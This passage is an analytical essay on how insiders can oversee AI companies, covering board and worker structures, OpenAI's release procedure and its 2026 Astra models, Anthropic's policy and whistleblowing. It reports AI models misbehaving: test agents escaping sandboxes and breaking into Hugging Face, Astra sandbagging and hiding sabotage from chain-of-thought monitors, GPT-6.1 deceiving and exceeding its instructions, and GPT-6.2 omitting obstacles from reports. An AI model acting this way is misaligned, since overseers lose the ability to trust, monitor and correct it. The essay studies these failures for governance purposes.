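The best-supported explanation for Sutskever's reversal is that he feared OpenAI would collapse, mainly because of pressure from his colleagues. Money may also have played a part. The reversal is hard to classify because he did respond to new evidence, but that evidence was about what his colleagues would do and gave him no reason to think Altman had been more candid. An organization's staff can overturn a finding this way without disputing it, by making it too damaging to act on.

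### The outside directors under the same pressure

With Altman and Brockman off the board, four directors remained. After Sutskever changed sides, the outside directors still had three of the four votes, enough to keep Altman out. They gave in about two days after Sutskever did.

They had also taken a harder line from the start. When the executives warned that losing Altman would destroy OpenAI and defeat its mission, Toner replied, as Sutskever recalled, that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever's own view at the time was that it "definitely" would not be. On Sunday night Murati told Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits".

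But the outside directors had also been bargaining. Altman complained to Murati that they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back", and wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get them to agree on an arrangement. When the outside directors gave way, they made an independent investigation a condition of their departure, according to the journalist Ronan Farrow in the interview *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*. D'Angelo kept his seat. Altman was reinstated as chief executive but did not rejoin the board until March 2024, almost four months after his removal.

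The difference is what one would expect from their positions. The outside directors had no OpenAI salary or shares to protect, and they did not have to work alongside the staff every day. Toner and McCauley came in about as often as the board met. Still, this compares three people with one, and they may have differed in temperament or in how they understood the mission.

Distance also weakened the outside directors, because they relied on Murati and Sutskever for much of their evidence and needed both to persuade the staff, which neither did. Toner testified that Murati wanted the board to "legitimize" its decision before she would serve as interim chief executive, and that she did not tell her team that her conversations with directors had influenced the decision. Toner said Murati was "waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and did not realise that her own position would shape the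 outcome.

Despite his knowledge of the company, Sutskever misjudged how strongly his colleagues would react to the dismissal. WilmerHale found that the board as a whole had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not expected it to destabilise the company.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI*, argues that the dismissal would have held if the board, Murati and Sutskever had explained their reasons from the start. The petition offers some support for this, because in it employees complained that the board had given no evidence for its accusations. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he "never got clarity" about them either. The evidence was in a memo that its author had sent in a form designed to disappear. Secrecy protected the memo from Altman but also kept the board from convincing anyone else. Publishing it would have been risky too, because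 Lightcap, Kwon and others could have contradicted claims that nobody had checked with them.

### The case for reversing

Several people with direct knowledge think Altman's return was the right outcome. Murati said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart without it, according to iFeng's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg story. Her view is more persuasive than a supporter's would be because she has also criticized Altman's leadership. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* reported WilmerHale's finding that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's "conduct did not mandate removal". Taylor, who became the board's chair, testified in 2026 that Altman had been "forthright" with him and the other directors.

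A director who cared only about safety could also have voted for Altman's return. If most of the staff had moved to Microsoft, Altman would have led many of the same people in building similar systems there, and the nonprofit's directors would have had no say over any of it. The board might therefore have lost its oversight by standing by its decision to fire him.

The argument is strong if the staff would have left, but nobody knows how many would have. Signing a petition alongside 700 colleagues is easier than changing employers, and Shear had barely begun work. Another problem is that if directors should give way whenever enough employees threaten to leave, a popular chief executive is safe from dismissal whatever the board discovers. The directors' formal power also weakens as the company becomes more dependent on that person.

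The way Altman returned also affected oversight. Even if the new directors, Taylor and Summers, were entirely fair, the people the old board had tried to restrain had influenced the choice of the next one. Nadella acknowledged that he and colleagues had discussed 14 people who might join the board if Altman came back, and that Microsoft's group had vetoed at least two. He described this input as suggestions. McCauley doubted whether Taylor could be impartial, since Altman had proposed him earlier and Taylor had mentioned their long acquaintance. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt either man's independence.

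### Directors whom the staff elect

Sutskever sat on the board as a founder and senior scientist. Nobody had elected him to speak for employees, and no law specifically protected him if he opposed the chief executive. In several European countries, by contrast, codetermination laws give employees the right to choose some of the people who oversee the company.

Germany has the best-known system. Its stock corporations have a management board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints and monitors the managers and can dismiss them. Nobody may sit on both. Employees generally elect a third of the supervisory board in companies with more than 500 workers, and half in those with more than 2,000. Where the seats are evenly split, the shareholders' side can still choose the chair, who has a second vote to break a tie. Coal and steel companies have separate rules that give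 employees more power.

A German stock corporation with 770 employees and a supervisory board of six would have two directors elected by staff. Altman could not have sat on that board while running the company, so Sutskever could have sent his memo to every member. German law also forbids the company to obstruct employee representatives or put them at a disadvantage because of their work on the board, though they can still be dismissed from their ordinary jobs. Many also belong to the works council, which represents employees in day-to-day matters and whose members have much stronger protection against dismissal.

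These rules make an employee director less dependent on the chief executive but more dependent on the staff. German employees can remove their representative with three quarters of the votes cast in a recall ballot. More than 90% of OpenAI's employees signed the petition for Altman's return. If they had voted the same way in a recall under that rule, they could have removed any elected director who refused to bring him back. Such a director would probably have felt more pressure than Sutskever did, because the employees threatening to leave could also have voted the director out.

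Management can also capture directors elected by staff, since secret payments can reach them as easily as they reach appointed directors. Klaus Volkert, who led Volkswagen's works council and sat on the company's supervisory board, received secret bonuses from the company for years, worth about €2 million in total. A German court sentenced him to prison in 2008.

A change in German law has allowed economists to study with some rigour how employee directors affect ordinary companies. Until August 1994, new stock corporations of any size had to give employees a third of the seats on their supervisory boards. The reform dropped this requirement for companies founded afterwards with fewer than 500 employees, but kept it for most older ones. Companies founded shortly before and after the date were otherwise similar, so later differences between them should mostly reflect the employee directors.

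Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021) used this comparison in *Labor in the Boardroom* and found no effect of employee directors on wages or on workers' share of income. They also tested an old worry that owners would invest less if employees sat on the board, because employees could later demand part of the return. Investment did not fall, and if anything the companies with employee directors built up more capital.

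The wage results could mean that elected directors did not simply use their seats to enrich the people who had voted for them, which would be reassuring. They could also mean that a one-third minority has too little power to change much, whichever side its members favour. The higher investment suggests that the directors made some difference, possibly by improving the exchange of information, but it does not show that they ever won a contested vote.

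A second test comes from Finland, where employees in companies with at least 150 workers gained a right in 1991 to representation on the board or on another management or advisory body. Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, in *Voice at Work*, compared how companies above and below that size changed after the reform. They found no effect on how often people quit, and at most small improvements in job security, health, pay and workers' own ratings of their jobs. Productivity and company survival rose slightly. Interviews and surveys suggested that representatives mainly helped staff and management share information, and did little to increase workers' power.

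The Finnish study is more relevant to safety than the German one because it measured employees' health. But its averages across companies don't show what happened when a representative objected to a particular hazard, and neither study tracked such objections or whether managers overrode them. Both studies also concern workers' own interests, while many of the risks from an AI model fall on people outside the company, who can't vote in a staff election. Elected directors might still notice and raise those risks. The results give no reason to expect that these directors would outvote management, but some reason to think they would help a board hear what employees know.

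### Swedish safety representatives

Sweden gives some employees a narrower but much stronger power. Workplaces with at least five employees must have a safety representative, who is usually an ordinary worker chosen by the local union. Where no union has a collective agreement with the employer, the employees choose the representative themselves. Under the Work Environment Act, this person can halt work in four steps:

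1. The representative finds that a job poses an immediate and serious danger to an employee's life or health.
2. The representative asks the employer to remove the danger.
3. If the employer does not, the representative orders the work to stop.
4. The work stays stopped until the Swedish Work Environment Authority, the government's safety inspectorate, decides whether it may continue.

The representative does not have to pay for losses the stoppage causes, even if the inspector later disagrees. Employers may not obstruct representatives or give them worse conditions because of what they do in the role. Representatives carry out their duties during paid working time.

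The main strength of this arrangement is that an employer who disagrees with the representative cannot resume work by pressuring them to give in. Restarting requires a ruling from someone outside the company. At OpenAI, the decision became harder to sustain each day as more people signed the petition and Microsoft's offer became more definite. No outside body could keep things as they were while it examined the memo. The table compares the two roles with that of a German employee director.

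| | Sutskever at OpenAI | German employee director | Swedish safety representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the overseer? | Other directors | Employees | The local union, or employees |
| Who can remove the overseer? | A majority of directors | Employees, by a three-quarters vote; a court for serious cause | The union or employees, not the employer |
| What can the overseer do alone? | Cast one vote | Cast one vote | Stop dangerous work |
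| Who decides if others disagree? | A majority of directors | A majority of the board, with a casting vote for the chair | A government inspector |

The Swedish representative's power to stop work is temporary by design. An inspector can let the work restart within hours, and should if the representative was mistaken. This makes it easier to justify giving one employee so much authority, since a wrong decision delays work only for a limited time. It also means the representative doesn't have to win the whole argument alone.

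A representative who uses a legal right to stop work still has to face a supervisor who has missed a deadline and colleagues who may have thought the job was safe. Some representatives will hesitate for the same reasons that other employees stay silent, and a count of stoppages would miss those cases. The law therefore gives good reason to expect a stoppage to hold once a representative orders it, but it is not evidence that representatives order one whenever they should.

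The Swedish power to halt work would also need changes before it could cover the release of an AI model. A Swedish safety representative acts on immediate danger to employees, such as an unstable scaffold, which an inspector can visit and assess. A model may harm people outside the company months later, and experts may disagree about whether the danger exists. A safety representative at an AI company could halt a release pending a ruling only if an outside body had the access and expertise to rule quickly. Without such a body, the halt would last as long as the representative could resist pressure from the rest of the company.

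## Safety teams and release decisions at AI companies, 2023 to 2026

A Swedish safety representative can stop a dangerous job, and an inspector then decides when it restarts. People who test AI models for dangerous abilities have less power. At OpenAI, they report to a committee of insiders that advises the chief executive, who decides whether to release the model. When OpenAI holds a model back, outsiders may struggle to tell whether an overseer stood firm or the chief executive simply agreed with the advice.

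### From test result to release at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's procedure for AI abilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, with two thresholds for each area. A model at the High threshold significantly adds to an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold could create a new kind of danger, so OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

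A finding goes through five steps:

1. Staff run automated tests, with warning scores fixed in advance, and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company.
2. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for deeper tests first, such as attacks by human experts.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff report on the safeguards. The group then recommends release, further checks or changes.
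4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision.
5. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision and demand information. The board can reverse it.

| | Who appoints them? | Who can overrule them? | Who hears from them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing staff | OpenAI's managers | The Safety Advisory Group | The Safety Advisory Group |
| Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or designee, for a year at a time | The chief executive or designee | The chief executive or designee; other employees can request a summary |
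| Chief executive or designee | The board | The board | The board's committee, which can demand reports |

The group makes the final decision on whether the policy covers a doubtful case, but it only advises on releases. Executives can act without waiting for its advice because the group, in OpenAI's wording, cannot "filibuster". Under the policy, the group should keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". This is sensible when two fixes work equally well, but it may also encourage members to narrow their advice before anyone has objected.

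One-year terms do little to loosen members' ties to the people they oversee, because members are company leaders before, during and after their year in the group, and the chief executive decides who gets another term. A member who opposes a release may soon need a favour from the person who wanted it.

Caputo (2024) pointed out in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* that OpenAI's board relies for its information on groups whose members the chief executive chooses. If the testers see a danger and the Safety Advisory Group disagrees, the warning may not reach the board.

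Caputo was describing the framework's original version, from December 2023, under which the group could send cases to the board as well as to executives. In the 2025 version, the group's recommendations go to executives, and the board's committee has to ask about them. On paper, the committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved, as OpenAI (2025) told governments before a summit in Paris, but directors can only ask about a disagreement if they suspect there is one.

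OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written later to satisfy Californian and European law, keeps this chain of decisions but adds a requirement that OpenAI record why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. A later reviewer can then check whether those conditions have arisen, which is harder when the only record is an approval.

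### The review that GPT-4 Turbo may have skipped

In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft jointly ran the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models before release. In Murati's video deposition, shown in court in May 2026, a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth when he said the legal department had cleared a new model to skip this review. She answered "no", Harrison Dupré reported. She also agreed that Altman had undermined her in her job.

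The outside directors alleged that the model was GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever made the same complaint in his memo, but he relied largely on what Murati had told him, so the two accounts are not independent.

If Murati is right, this was an attempted bypass. Unlike the reversal of the board's decision that November, it would have kept the Deployment Safety Board from making a ruling at all. Its members might not even have known that there was something to rule on, so protecting them from dismissal would have made no difference.

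The 2025 framework closes part of this gap by letting the Safety Advisory Group decide which models the policy covers. An executive who wants an exemption must now get the group's agreement or proceed without it, and OpenAI has promised to document the group's decisions and reasons. A false report of what the lawyers said should be less useful now that they no longer settle the question. The group still depends on someone telling it about any model whose coverage is in doubt.

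### Astra: a possible danger halts some of the work

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks, according to *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026). One of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had lowered the agents' safeguards for the tests. Soon afterwards, OpenAI staff found worrying results in Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the break-in.

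A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face break-in | Paused some training of its latest models, including Astra, for two weeks |
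| 6 August | Concluded that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra |
| 7 August | Announced this, and paused Astra work that fell short of stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned training run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra |
| 1 September | Declared Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient for release |
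| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

This episode counts in favour of insiders. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had reached its conclusion the night before, after a few days of testing. It acted without waiting for proof of a danger it could not rule out. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said that OpenAI had volunteered its plans to delay the release. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he was proud the company was "erring on the side of caution".

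Later tests supported the early warning. Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes another test in which Astra exploited two previously unreported flaws.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Under a new procedure described in the same post, the monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams about the most serious alerts. The teams have 30 minutes to establish that an alert is false, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't.

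This is OpenAI's closest equivalent to the Swedish power to stop work. Work pauses when there is doubt, so a safety engineer does not have to prove the danger to impatient colleagues first. But the research team, whose work is at stake, helps judge the alert, and no outside inspector decides when work resumes.

OpenAI followed its own written rule less strictly than its announcements might suggest. The 2025 framework required it to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August it stopped some of the work, wrote stricter controls, and let work that met them continue. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but on 18 August it was still promising to do so.

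OpenAI could fairly reply that the rule required it to write those controls, and that on 7 August it had only failed to rule out the danger. But the company was deciding what "safe enough" meant while the release of an important product depended on the answer. A standard written a year earlier would have been harder to weaken, although it might have fitted the actual model badly.

### The terms of Astra's release

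OpenAI released Astra 28 days after concluding that it might be Critical. Selected organisations got access first, and paying customers were due to follow within days (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Only a small group of testers could initially use its strongest hacking abilities. OpenAI also warned customers that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

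The original decision to pause had narrowed to a release with restrictions, and new evidence may have justified the change. In OpenAI's tests of disguised or manipulative requests for help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on further filters and monitoring to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve, that Astra did not refuse.

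The company also placed tempting targets around very hard hacking tasks to see whether a model would attack them instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but it would be weaker evidence if Astra had recognised the trap. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as highly aware of evaluations, sometimes without mentioning it.

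However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Much of OpenAI's monitoring depends on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without detection and hide some kinds of sabotage. Tomek Korbak, another OpenAI safety researcher, said he was "deeply worried" by the trend, according to Transformer's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra, launched on Thursday, is “the world’s most intelligent and aligned model”*.

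Korbak's remark shows that at least one insider felt able to voice a concern publicly during a launch, though he may not have opposed the release.

OpenAI's posts about Astra attribute every decision to "we". Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group would have judged whether the model was Critical, and Altman or his designee would have decided to release it. The insiders' finding held. Nobody persuaded the company to drop it, and the evidence for it grew. OpenAI has not published the group's advice on the release, so it is unknown whether the company followed it. The group may have recommended exactly the terms OpenAI chose, or wanted another month before release.

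The circumstances also favoured caution. After the Hugging Face break-in, an executive who ignored a warning about hacking would obviously have risked the company's reputation. In the earlier extension of Tirole's model, this means a high chance of discovery, p, and a large penalty, F. A warning about a less familiar danger, with no recent incident, would be a harder test of whether safety decisions hold.

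### GPT-6.1: a cancelled launch

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jain also said it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authority and one of reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

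This is stronger evidence for oversight by insiders than the Astra slowdown. OpenAI gave up a specific product close to its launch because of its own test results. The Wall Street Journal reported the news before the company confirmed it, which makes it less likely that OpenAI cancelled the launch mainly to win praise for caution.

Jain explained the decision in public, but her title does not show whether she made it. Under the framework, she could have made the final decision only if Altman had designated her. Otherwise, an executive took the safety staff's advice. That is a good result for oversight, but it is not the same as an overseer prevailing against an executive who wanted to launch.

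The cancellation was probably also easier than stopping a flagship model would have been. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so its customers already had a powerful new model. Those customers would notice and dislike deception and overreach, so the product team had its own reason to hold back. Tirole's G, the gain from hiding bad news, was therefore fairly small. It would be larger for a model that served customers well and endangered only other people.

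Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. One good decision doesn't answer that objection, because a company that is free to cancel a launch for safety reasons is also free to go ahead with the next one.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests and safeguards, appeared seven weeks later, on 17 November. OpenAI's summary, which Mowshowitz goes through point by point, described GPT-6.2 Astra as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether a model behaves as intended. But the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought.

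OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 because it exceeded its authority and because of how it reported its actions. The omissions resemble the second fault, but GPT-6.1 may have been far worse, in which case releasing GPT-6.2 was consistent with the September decision. OpenAI may also have fixed the first fault in GPT-6.2. Its headline comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, the last model it had released, so they do not show how much GPT-6.2 improved on GPT-6.1.

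Between the two releases, OpenAI also adjusted GPT-6.2's refusals after finding that the model had become easier to manipulate, and strengthened its protection against rivals who train their own models on its answers. GPT-6.2 Astra was also OpenAI's first release to meet its High threshold for AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz gives OpenAI credit for admitting this but doubts that the added monitoring would be enough when it mattered most.

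A published pass mark would make such cases easier to judge. If OpenAI had stated in September how often a model may misreport its work, readers could have checked in November whether GPT-6.2 met the same standard. Without a pass mark, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the model had improved or OpenAI had lowered its standard. One drawback is that developers might train a model to pass the published test without making it more honest. OpenAI could reduce that risk by publishing the permitted failure rate and keeping the test questions secret.

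### Anthropic's officer and its promise to pause

Anthropic gives a larger role to one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy, first published in 2023, sets out what the company must do as its models become more dangerous. Under the 2024 version, staff reported on a model's abilities and safeguards, and other internal teams commented. The officer and the chief executive then made the final decision together on whether to release the model. Before releasing it, they had to notify the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose directors.

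Formally, this officer has more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, because the officer approves releases and the group only advises on them. Telling the board before a release is also better than leaving it to ask, because directors can still object. But in 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Like Sutskever at OpenAI, Kaplan knew the technology very well and had a large personal stake in the company he was checking.

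Staff who thought Anthropic was breaking the policy could tell the officer anonymously. The 2024 version also called for protection against retaliation and a route to the board for complaints about the officer's own conduct. The route to the board matters because the officer both approves decisions and hears complaints about them.

Anthropic also has internal red teams, including one that looks for weaknesses in the company's safety arguments. In 2025 it published that team's critique alongside a report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Publishing a critique makes it harder for managers to narrow the findings quietly, though they still choose which critiques to publish.

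In February 2026 Anthropic changed the policy that all these people applied. Earlier versions committed the company to pause training or hold back a model if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did. The new version dropped that commitment. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, which could leave the world less safe. It kept a narrower promise to delay in some circumstances when it was ahead of its rivals, and promised to publish regular risk reports.

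The argument has some force, because a pause by one company does little good if customers move to a more dangerous model, and a promise that nobody expects the company to keep is not much of a safeguard. OpenAI has a similar clause that lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided that OpenAI announces the change, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival.

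For an overseer, though, a changed rule can be worse than a reversed decision. If a company has firmly promised to pause, an officer who objects to a release can point to the promise, and executives have to explain why they are breaking it. Once the promise is gone, no rule supports the objection, so executives don't need to overrule it. The officer instead has to win an argument about competition, which the chief executive may know more about.

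The change was public, and Anthropic gave its reasons. It doesn't show that any particular safety decision at the company failed to hold. Under the 2024 version, the chief executive and the officer proposed changes to the policy, and the board had to approve them. An overseer who helps to propose a weaker rule may sincerely think it is wiser, or may have come to see competition as the founders do. The outcome looks the same in either case, as it did with the students who yielded in Asch's experiments.

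### Would protection from removal help?

Caputo proposes that AI companies borrow from independent government agencies. The leaders of the US Federal Reserve, for example, serve staggered 14-year terms, and a president can remove them only for cause. The Federal Reserve also pays its own way from interest on the securities it holds. Caputo suggests three similar changes for OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and the testing team that reports to it:

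- Members would have protection against removal.
- The board would ratify appointments.
- A separate fund, which did not depend on the company's growth, would pay for their work.

Protection against removal would address the weakness of one-year terms, which let the chief executive drop a difficult member by waiting for the term to end. Longer terms would also let members build up experience, which Caputo thinks yearly turnover prevents, but they would give members more time to form ties. That matters less if the ties are with other overseers rather than with the product team.

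The proposal has a gap, however, because members of the group are company leaders with other jobs, and a rule that protects their seats does not protect those jobs. Germany's employee directors have the same problem. A separate fund would not help much either if members own shares that rise in value after a successful launch. The firewall would work only if membership were a full-time post, with pay and promotion outside the chief executive's control.

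The value of board ratification depends on the board, and the 2023 crisis showed that a chief executive can influence who sits on it. Ratification would still force the chief executive to explain an odd choice to the board, and directors might listen more readily to a warning from a member they had approved.

Caputo concedes that these protections would slow decisions and use resources that could go towards useful products. He also thinks outside regulation would still be necessary. A member with secure tenure could also be wrong and would be hard to replace. This is less of a worry while the group only advises, but it would become serious if a company also gave members a veto.

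None of the OpenAI cases shows that fear of removal changed a safety decision. In the GPT-4 Turbo dispute the alleged problem was a bypass, and in 2026 the company acted on its testers' warnings even though they had no protection from removal. The case for the reform rests on members softening their advice before they give it, which leaves little public trace. Caputo reported in 2024 that almost half of OpenAI's safety researchers had left since the old board was replaced, which at least suggests that many expected little influence if they stayed.

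A smaller change might achieve more for the effort. OpenAI could require executives to notify the board's committee whenever they reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice or act without it. The committee would then know when to ask questions. Executives could still release the model, but they would know that directors would hear about the disagreement.

### Would internal auditors help?

Schuett proposes an internal audit team that reports to the board, which addresses a different weakness. Auditors would check whether the company followed its own procedure when the Safety Advisory Group judged whether a model was safe enough. They would need to understand the testing team's work well enough to notice when something was missing, but they would not need to be better hackers than that team.

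The OpenAI cases suggest specific jobs for auditors. In 2023 an auditor could have asked Jason Kwon what legal advice he had given about GPT-4 Turbo, looked for a record of the safety board's approval, and reported the answer to every director. That might have taken a few days, and whatever the answer, it would have given the outside directors a checked account instead of one executive's recollection.

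In August 2026 auditors could have confirmed that OpenAI did not resume its paused Astra work until the work met the new security rules. In November they could have compared the standard GPT-6.1 failed with the one GPT-6.2 passed. They could have done this confidentially, without publishing a test that developers could then train towards.

Regular audits also make silence riskier by raising p, the chance of discovery in the extended version of Tirole's model. Protection against removal instead lowers what an overseer loses by speaking. The two reforms would support each other, since a tester who knows that an auditor will read the original results has a reason to report them in full and an excuse to give annoyed colleagues.

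Auditors are insiders too, and many of those surveyed had been told to change their findings. Reporting to the board helps only if the board also controls the auditors' budget and chooses their head. Otherwise the chief executive still has power over them, as with the other overseers.

Speed is the other difficulty. OpenAI took 28 days to go from a possible Critical finding to a release, while an audit team that works to an annual plan might not review that decision until two more models had come out. A team at an AI company would need standing access to test results and release records, and permission to go to the board during a launch. Even then, it could only warn the directors, who would have to decide whether to overrule the chief executive. OpenAI's directors would make that decision knowing that most of the directors who fired Sam Altman in November 2023 left the board when he was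 reinstated.

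## What happens to insiders who report outside their chain of command

An employee who believes that managers have suppressed a safety finding can take it to the board, a regulator, a journalist or an outside safety group. Doing so may bring the finding to light, but it puts the employee's job and working relationships at risk. Most of the evidence on what happens next comes from corporate fraud and workplace safety, where researchers have many more cases to study than in AI.

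### Who exposes fraud, and what it costs them

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of the cases, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person alleged that the company had fired them, pushed them into quitting or significantly changed their duties.

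The 82% figure comes from fewer than 40 cases and relies on the employees' own accounts. It also leaves out people who stayed anonymous, who may have escaped punishment for that reason.

Rewards seem to matter too. American law lets people who expose fraud against the government sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. These rewards are most relevant in industries that bill the government heavily, such as healthcare. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

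Surveys include people whose cases never make the news. In the 2020 survey by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American non-profit, 79% of US employees who had reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation, up from 44% in 2017. The survey counts slights, such as being ignored by a supervisor, as well as dismissal, and it relies on respondents' own judgment of why they were treated badly. Such a large jump in three years is a reason to be careful with both figures, but even 44% is high enough to deter a cautious person.

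In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing*, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied what happened when American states made unemployment benefits more generous, which reduced the financial cost of losing a job without making employers more tolerant. Employees then filed more safety complaints with the federal workplace safety regulator, which suggests that fear of dismissal had been holding some complaints back.

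For a researcher at an AI company, unemployment benefits are trivial compared with shares that may be worth millions. This suggests that whoever controls those shares strongly influences whether the researcher speaks up.

### Why the famous cases mislead

Reports that managers accept and act on rarely become public, so published cases overrepresent ignored reports and punished employees.

Suppose 1,000 employees each raise a concern. Managers deal with 900 of the concerns but punish 45 of the people who raised them. They ignore the other 100 concerns. Of the employees they ignore, 80 let the matter drop and 20 go to a regulator or a newspaper, and 16 of those 20 lose their jobs. Someone who studied only those 20 would find that 80% were punished, while the rate among all 1,000 employees is about 6% (61 people).

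The low figure is the right one for an employee deciding whether to mention a worry to a manager, but the high one is more relevant once the manager has ignored the worry and the employee is thinking of going outside. Neither figure measures whether going outside would fix the problem.

The AI cases below have the same bias, since the public record contains many departures but few cases where a company acted on an internal safety finding without public pressure. In one such case, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 because of its own test results, and nobody had to resign or write an open letter.

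### OpenAI's exit agreements and the 2024 letter

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's net worth. After the news site Vox revealed the terms, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized, and the company told current and former employees that it would not cancel vested equity, whatever they had signed.

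OpenAI said that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. That is to its credit, but the threat of cancellation can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat reprinted in full. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because those laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, and many of the risks they feared broke no law. They asked companies to make four promises:

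- No agreement would forbid criticism about risks.
- Employees could report concerns anonymously to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organization.
- Employees could discuss risks publicly if they protected trade secrets.
- If other channels failed, companies would not punish employees who disclosed confidential information about risks.

The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

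Two months earlier, OpenAI had dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner worked on a safety team and Izmailov had spent time on one. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that it was unclear what the researchers had leaked.

Aschenbrenner later gave his own account, which Mowshowitz discussed in *OpenAI #8*. He said that after a security incident, he sent the board a memo about the company's security, and human resources gave him an official warning for it. When OpenAI dismissed him, he said, he was told that the memo was why he was getting "a firing and not a warning". He said the alleged leak was a safety planning document that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment after removing sensitive material. OpenAI denied that the concerns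 he raised had led to his departure.

If his account is accurate, even a report to the company's own directors can count against an employee. A second channel to the board protects overseers only if managers cannot punish them for using it.

A company can also weaken an overseer's position without dismissing anyone. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described a pattern in which a technology company responds to public dissent by breaking up the team concerned and making its work "everyone's responsibility". OpenAI closed several such teams, according to The Next Web:

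| Team | When it closed | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, on controlling future AI systems | May 2024 | Both leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left |
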